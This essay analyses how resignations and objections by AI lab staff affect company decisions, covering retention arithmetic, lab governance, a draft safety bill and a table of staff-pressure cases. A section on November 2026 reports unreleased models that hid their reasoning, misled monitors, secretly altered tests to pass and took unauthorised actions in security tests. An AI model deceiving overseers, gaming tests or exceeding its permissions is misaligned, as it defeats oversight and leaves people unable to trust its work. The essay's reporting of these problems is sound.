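An employee who resigns quietly gives the public no information and her managers little. They may learn something from an exit interview, but they can easily decide that she was tired or wanted more money. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI quietly, and outsiders learned of his complaint only when reporters obtained his message to colleagues. Alberto thinks many people have left the industry for Coxon's reasons and get no coverage because journalists prefer stories about people who move from one lab to another. He may be right, but quiet exits are hard to count.

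A public resignation informs everyone, and it is more convincing when the employee gives up money by leaving. Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so nobody could say that he was promoting the company's stock. He still had equity in OpenAI, so criticising that company put his own money at risk. But once he had resigned, Anthropic could not change his mind by changing its behaviour, and he had lost whatever power he had as an employee.

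A threat to leave gives staff influence for as long as their employer takes it seriously. To be credible, the threat needs a specific condition that the company can meet, and the staff making it need somewhere else to go and the willingness to go there. OpenAI's staff had all three in November 2023, when most of them threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft. A researcher who says she will leave "if safety doesn't improve" hasn't given her managers a condition they could tell they had met.

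One person's threat to resign is also usually too small to delay a launch. If a delay would cost a lab $500 million and losing an engineer would cost it $20 million, the lab will let her go and launch on time. It would have to lose 25 such engineers to match the cost of the delay. One person's threat is more likely to win something that costs the lab less, such as another week of testing or a written answer to a concern.

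Coxon, who had resigned, seems to have seen this. In his last post, he asked lab researchers whether they would want to start training a superintelligent model without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He urged them to use the moment to demand different conditions, in effect asking them to bargain before they resigned.

### How departures change the staff who remain

Resignations can leave a lab with fewer cautious people, even if each one makes sense for the person who resigns. In a hypothetical lab of 100 staff, 30 are seriously concerned about how it operates. Each year, 30 percent of the concerned staff and 10 percent of the rest leave. The lab fills every vacancy, but only 20 percent of the replacements are concerned.

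| | Concerned | Not concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Leave during the year | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Remain | 21 | 63 | 84 |
| Replacements | 3.2 | 12.8 | 16 |
| After one year | 24.2 | 75.8 | 100 |

After two years, about 20 of the 100 are concerned, and after five years, about 13. The number eventually settles just below 8. Nobody has changed their mind, and management has dismissed no one. An executive who hears fewer objections each year might think the lab has dealt with the problems. The managers of Hirschman's railway similarly stopped hearing from their most demanding customers.

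Most of the early fall happens because concerned staff leave faster than their colleagues. If they left at the same 10 percent rate as everyone else, 28 would remain after two years. Replacing them through hiring would be very hard, because 56 percent of recruits would have to be concerned just to keep the number at 30.

Rapid growth can have a similar effect. If the lab doubled to 200 people without losing anyone, and a fifth of the recruits were concerned, the concerned share would fall from 30 to 25 percent, nearly as much as in a year of departures. Anthropic roughly doubled its staff in 2026, so its recruits' views may matter more than those of the people who left. Zarkesh thinks the company selects for altruistic people, which could make its recruits more worried than those in the example.

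The example leaves out persuasion. If a resignation makes colleagues think harder, it could offset the loss of concerned staff. Six of the 76 unconcerned staff, or about one in 13, would have to become concerned in the first year to bring the number of concerned staff back to 30. A well-argued public resignation might persuade that many, but a quiet one almost certainly wouldn't.

Some evidence exists on how many people leave these labs, but not on how many of them were worried. Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. If people leave at a steady rate, about 11 percent leave Anthropic each year and about 18 percent leave OpenAI. The example's overall rate of 16 percent is therefore realistic,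 but the gap between its 30 and 10 percent rates is invented.

Marks's observation that concern generally rises with seniority counts against the example. If worried people left much faster, those who had stayed the longest should be among the least worried. But senior people may have other reasons for concern, such as seeing more of the evidence. A lab could test the idea by asking recruits how worried they are, repeating the question every year, and comparing the answers of those who later left with those of people who stayed.

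### Discussion after Coxon resigned

Many of Coxon's colleagues already agreed with him. In *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, Isaac and Conger quote an Anthropic employee who wrote of his message, "It's just public-facing now". Coxon had written that executives and senior researchers spoke carefully to the press but expressed fear in private. His resignation may therefore have shown staff what their colleagues believed more than it changed their own views.

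Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, argues that such replies from people who had stayed explain why the thread spread so far. Coxon's account alone would have been one person's claim, but Anthropic's head of alignment science confirmed it and added a number. If every worried employee had resigned before Coxon did, nobody inside would have been left to confirm it.

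Staff, mainly at Anthropic, also learned that they could say such things under their own names. Dario Amodei told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", so it would have been awkward to punish Hubinger for agreeing too. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers a few weeks later, and whatever its reasons, its staff may have drawn a different conclusion.

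Coxon and Amodei agreed more about the danger than about what to do. Coxon had written that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to paddo, Amodei therefore gave up nothing by agreeing. However, an employee who wants a pause no longer has to persuade her chief executive that the danger is real before arguing about how far to slow down.

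It is less certain that staff discussed safety more after the resignation. Journalists may have started paying attention to conversations that staff were already having. A count of employees who raised a safety concern for the first time that September, compared with counts for earlier months, would be better evidence than quotations from a group chat.

### What a few prominent departures can't show

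The table lists only five people, while roughly 15,000 work at frontier labs. Their cases show that thoughtful employees with direct experience can conclude that they should leave, but not how common that conclusion is. Departures that happen close together may also have different causes. Sharma left Anthropic around the same time as three other well-known employees, and PC Gamer notes that the others seemed to be staying in or near the industry. One of them, Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, went to OpenAI.

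How widely a warning spreads is a poor guide to how much attention it deserves. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's 100 million views with 6.1 million for Leike's very similar post in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's. Leike was much more senior than Coxon and had worked directly on safety. But by September 2026 the public had turned against the industry's data centres and was readier to listen. Lichtenberg also cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is almost no help in judging whether Coxon was right.

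The publicity was also partly planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, according to paddo, who treats this as an ordinary press embargo. The planning doesn't weaken his argument, but it is a reason not to judge how alarmed other researchers were by the size of his audience.

Low turnover also does not show that staff are content. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) observes that Anthropic had largely escaped the public criticism that departing researchers directed at OpenAI. However, a lab where everyone agrees with the strategy could have the same retention rate as one where a third of the staff are waiting for their shares to vest.

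## What staff objections have changed, and who decides

Many people who stay at a lab say they can do more good inside it than outside. Whether they're right depends on what happens after they object. Employees are heard when someone who could act on their objection considers it. They have influence when the objection changes the decision, and authority when they can make or block the decision themselves. Suppose an engineer writes a memo arguing that a safety test was too easy. If the head of research answers it, he has heard her. If he orders another week of testing because of it, she has influenced him. But only the executives who approve the release have authority over it, and they can launch the model whatever the extra tests find.

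Staff influence is hard to prove because nobody can observe what would have happened without the objection. An executive who had already decided to wait may thank his staff for persuading him. He may also drop a plan before anyone objects because he expects an outcry. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. In that case, staff have influenced him without saying anything, and there is no record of it.

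### Who can approve or stop a model

At OpenAI, executives decide on releases after advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the corporation's directors. Almost the same people sat on both boards at the time, so the non-profit was hardly an independent check on the company.

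Formal authority also depends on other people accepting it. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff reversed their decision within five days, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Sundar Pichai, who answers to the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google's two founders together control a majority of shareholder votes because their shares carry extra votes. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by Alex Turner, describes what happened to DeepMind's attempts to limit Google's control. Hassabis has said that the 2014 sale agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. He told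 his biographer that he first wanted safety guarantees that didn't rely on trust, but then decided to build trust and have a seat "at the table". In February 2025 he co-wrote the post announcing that Google had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

Anthropic divides authority among five classes of shares, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out from the company's prospectus.

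| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters, including the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share, 49.9% in total |
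| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Generally no vote |

Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can outvote every other shareholder. The trust does not manage daily operations, and it could dismiss Dario Amodei only through the directors it elects.

The trust's majority on the board also depends on a seventh director whom it can't choose alone. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors directly and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful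 AI?*. If the trustees wanted to hold back a model that the founders wanted to release, a director both sides had accepted could cast the deciding vote. Directors may vote as they see fit, so the outcome isn't certain.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a "failsafe" in the trust's original design that also let a large enough majority of shareholders amend it without the trustees' consent. Employees have some power here because their votes and the founders' can together overrule the trust, but this doesn't let staff stop a launch.

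Governments can overrule all these bodies. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

### Public benefit status and a stock market listing

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. This duty lets directors delay a profitable model for safety reasons with much less fear of a shareholder lawsuit. But it does little to make them delay one, because members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance, and courts will accept almost any reasonable decision by well-informed directors with no personal stake in it.

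Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made it much easier for an employee to bring such a case. To sue over the balance, shareholders of a private public benefit corporation need at least 2 percent of its shares, which at Anthropic would be worth about $30 billion. Once the company is listed, $2 million in shares is enough, and around half of Anthropic's staff may own $10 million or more. An employee who sued would probably lose, but the case might force the company to hand over documents.

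A listed company must also be careful about what it tells investors. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, reports that after the listing Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud. An employee who knew that executives had cut short a safety review to meet a sales target might therefore have a protected complaint if she reasonably believed that the company was deceiving investors, but the model's danger alone would not be enough.

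The listing gives outside investors little control. The prospectus warns that Anthropic may make decisions that conflict with investors' "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. The founders' votes would help them put the public benefit first in that case, if they wanted to, but also protect them from employee shareholders who think they are failing to do so.

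### The removed pause pledge

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic adopted a more flexible Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its pledge to pause training. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them after consulting the trust, so none of them had to consult staff.

The company mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

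GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a second justification, which is more about how staff behave. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very expensive pause, everyone judging the test results had a reason to find that it hadn't. Under the new policy, an engineer may find it easier to report an alarming score because she isn't also asking her colleagues to stop work. But the old pledge required the company to show that continuing was safe. Now an employee who wants a pause has to persuade executives that continuing is dangerous, which is harder when the evidence is unclear.

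Little is known about any internal debate. Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new policy and argued for it publicly. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. According to Semafor, a board member defended the change as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Both supporters were senior. No employee seems to have said publicly that they tried to save the pledge. Most staff may have agreed with dropping it, or those who disagreed may have argued only internally.

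### A 25-page proposal at Google DeepMind

In early 2026 Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, began campaigning against Google's sale of cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security. He then tried to stop the company from agreeing to unrestricted military use of its models. He thought Google was unlikely to refuse the Pentagon outright, so he wrote a 25-page counteroffer with contract language and ways to oversee how the military used the models. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner says he wrote it in his own time and had experts in military and surveillance law review it.

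Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says relatively junior staff gave it an initial review, and the senior staff never got back to him.

Turner also tried to win over Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whose departure he thought would be a disaster for the company. More than 100 employees had urged Dean to refuse any deal that crossed basic red lines, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Turner persuaded Dean to co-sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, then took him to lunch, hoping Dean would threaten to resign if Google signed the Pentagon deal. Turner believes Dean made no such threat, but admits he is guessing.

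Google signed the deal in late April, a few weeks after Turner sent his proposal. He learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a Signal group. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted the company would not give in. Google did not announce the deal to staff, but that day's internal newsletter included a note from Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, supporting the industry's "consensus" on lawful use.

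The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points out that "should not" doesn't bind the Pentagon. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Google described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

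Turner's proposal reached the chief executive in time to be used, and it came with expert advice. But by his account, nobody with authority gave him a reason for rejecting it, and he had nowhere to appeal. Google may have considered his ideas without telling him. It may also have concluded that the Pentagon would refuse his terms, since the government had punished Anthropic for insisting on similar limits. Turner lists this among the objections he expected. A short reply explaining this would have taken a few minutes, and he could then have tried to draft terms the Pentagon might accept.

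He resigned in June and concluded that people should stop telling themselves "a seat at the table works". That is too broad a lesson to draw from one contract negotiated under heavy government pressure, and he concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. But he is right to ask when concerned executives would use their influence if they didn't use it here. More than 20 directors and vice presidents had openly signed the staff letter against classified work, so the objectors had senior support. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October, also left over military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

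### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic was circulating a draft federal law on AI safety among members of Congress. The draft would determine who outside a lab could stop a dangerous model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it worked as follows:

1. A model had to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
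2. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
3. Only the Department of Commerce could then act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The bill barred other federal agencies from suspending it.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, adds that the judge would give the department's view no special weight and that any order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also override state laws on safety disclosures, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting* (2026) reports that Anthropic had urged Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law. Critics thought the draft fell well short of that standard.

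thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, collects many of their objections. Nathan Calvin argued that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. Bullock was kinder and called it "pretty reasonable", but weaker than a rival bill in the House. He also objected that auditors would need no government licence, so they could compete to offer labs the least demanding audit. From the other direction, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bill would cover too many companies and hurt start-ups.

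Anthropic had a reason to want a high bar. Parts of the Trump administration were hostile to the company, and an official with broad power to halt models could use it to extract political favours. Wiblin accepts this but argues that Anthropic could have let state attorneys general petition the court as well.

Two days after the leak, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, promised changes. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes him saying the company would clarify that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said it would also reconsider the risk thresholds and look for ways to stop labs from shopping around for lenient evaluators. Wiblin notes that none of these changes would let a state itself halt a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic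 could have handled the matter better, but blamed communication.

The company seems to have changed course because of outsiders. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) attributes the rewrite to criticism from safety specialists and legislators. thezvi had published quickly, partly so that Anthropic's employees could ask questions. Some may well have done so on Slack, but there is no public evidence that they did. Cimino says the company had shared the draft with only a small number of congressional offices. If most staff learned of the draft from Politico, they had no chance to improve it before it became embarrassing, even though its whistleblower protection rules directly affected them.

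### The unreleased models of November 2026

On November 24 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were in dispute over unreleased models. Some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. They had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control during tests.

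The sources blamed reinforcement learning for part of the problem. If a lab scores a model on how many programming tests it passes, the model can earn a high score by fixing the program or by secretly altering the tests, and a more capable model is better at finding the second method. If it also learns to write a plausible explanation, someone reading its reasoning may not notice the tampering. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had warned in September that models were becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them".

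Staff disagreed over whether to keep future models inside the companies and over whether to train new ones at all, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Another proposal was to offer the models' abilities only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. In *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026), many sources called executives "out of touch" with safety.

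OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company had announced a general halt by that day. OpenAI had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria but released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, a week before the report. Amodei's pause on general releases of advanced models therefore seems to have come within days of the Axios story.

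The pause resembles one of the options staff were debating, but they may not have caused it. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, and California had just sued OpenAI, either of which could have contributed. A pause on releases also wouldn't satisfy the people who wanted training to stop, because a lab can still use an unreleased model to do AI research. Many staff consider that the most dangerous use, and Anthropic recognises in its reply that internal models carry risks.

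Like the earlier reports of private chats, these anonymous accounts can't show how common the views are. Axios described its sources as familiar with the discussions, so some may not work at either company.

### The record of staff pressure

The table lists 11 cases from 2018 to 2026. The evidence that staff caused an outcome is strong when the decision came soon after their action, the company had shown no sign of planning it, and other explanations are weak.

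| Case | What staff wanted | Lever | Outcome | Evidence that staff caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | An end to Google's drone contract | Petition and resignations | Google did not renew it | Strong |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | His return and a new board | Threat to leave for Microsoft | Both | Strong, though investors also pressed for it |
| Computing power for Superalignment, 2023–24 | The 20% OpenAI had promised | Internal requests, then resignations | OpenAI dissolved the team | None, since staff failed |
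| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | No threats to vested shares | Refusal to sign, and press reports | OpenAI dropped the threat | Strong, jointly with the press |
| Monitoring of OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Better monitoring of new models | Warning to executives | Testing reportedly continued without it | None, since staff failed |
| Google's classified work, 2026 | Refusal or binding limits | Letters, lobbying and a 25-page proposal | Google signed | None, since staff failed |
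| Brockman's political donations, 2026 | An end to them | Slack and meetings | He dropped the second $25 million | Fairly strong |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government help to slow AI if needed | Open letter | Support from two labs, and some training pauses | Weak for the pauses |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Promise to revise it | None public |
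| DeepMind's non-disparagement clause, 2026 | Its removal | Public disclosure | Changed for recruits only | Strong, for a partial success |
| Unreleased models, 2026 | Stricter control or a halt to training | Internal argument and leaks | New requirements, and a pause on releases at Anthropic | Weak |

Wiblin calls the record of holding AI companies to account "actually pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort that has gone into it". He says this is because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that staff who come to see them as the villains will leave or be hard to replace. The dispute over Brockman's donations supports the second reason, since employees warned that the money could drive talent to Anthropic.

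His claim covers journalists, outside experts and campaigners as well as staff, and the table supports it better than it would a claim about staff alone. Staff got clear results in four cases, but in 2024 they needed Vox to publish OpenAI's documents, and in 2023 they needed Microsoft's job offers. They got a partial result in one case and failed in three. The results of the other three are unclear.

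The changes staff won were also fairly minor for the companies. None of the four clear successes delayed a model or closed off a major source of revenue. The training pauses of 2026 would be a far more important achievement, but it's unclear how much staff influenced them. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused partly in response to concerns that included the July letter. However, the letter hadn't asked them to pause, and both companies had just discovered that their models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests, which was reason enough to stop and investigate.

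A list of public cases can't give a reliable success rate. Suppose the press learns of four successes in five but only one failure in ten. Four known successes and three known failures would then imply about five actual successes and 30 actual failures, or one success in seven attempts. The press could also miss more successes than failures, because a manager who changes a plan after a good argument in a meeting gives journalists nothing to report. Wiblin's point about effort is stronger. Signing a letter is so easy that even a small chance of affecting a large decision may make it worthwhile, though Turner's campaign took months and ended with him unemployed.

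### Competition, antitrust law and revenue

Executives can grant a demand most easily when it doesn't help a rival. OpenAI lost nothing to Google by rewriting its exit agreements, whereas a lab that stops training while others continue may fall behind. But executives can argue that the company will fall behind in response to almost any delay, even one too short to matter much. Staff could ask for an estimate of how much two more weeks of testing would reduce sales and the company's lead, and compare it with the risk they are worried about.

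If every lab slowed together, none would fall behind, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A joint promise to delay new models could look like an agreement to limit supply, and a safety motive may not excuse it. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that this argument could not justify restricting competition. Anthropic has argued for legally enforceable ways for rivals to coordinate, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

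Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from pausing on its own, so it can't explain a refusal to do so. Companies that want to pause together can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge their plan. Employees whose executives cite antitrust law could reasonably ask whether their company has made such a request.

The need for revenue limits what managers will concede, even when no rival is involved. Anthropic had $16 billion in sales in the first half of 2026 and $750 billion in cloud liabilities, according to NDTV Profit. Those liabilities equal more than 23 years of sales at that rate. Anthropic's sales were growing very quickly, but it needs them to keep growing to meet obligations that large, so a long pause would be much harder for it to afford than for a small start-up.

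### Management's case against a staff vote

Managers have good reasons not to put a launch to a vote. Executives and directors are legally responsible for the result, while an engineer who votes for a reckless release can change jobs. Some decisions, such as shutting down a model that has escaped its test environment, are too urgent for a vote. Voters would also need to know the full test results. If only 200 of a lab's 5,000 employees had seen them, 96 percent of the staff would be voting without that information, and showing the results to everyone would make a leak much more likely.

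A staff vote might not favour safety, as the campaign for Altman's return suggests. Most staff don't work on safety, and many own shares that could rise in value after a launch. Employees also have no mandate from the public, who would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. An elected government has a better claim to decide whether a lab may take that risk.

These arguments are convincing reasons not to hold a staff vote on every release, but they don't justify leaving a serious objection unanswered, as Google apparently did with Turner's, or hiding a decision from staff until it is final. They also apply to executives, who own far more shares than most employees and weren't elected by the public either.

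German law offers a compromise. At companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the top executives. However, the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. A lab could start with one director elected by staff. That director would have to keep secrets and would usually lose a contested vote, but could read the test results, question the executives and insist that the minutes record an objection before a launch.
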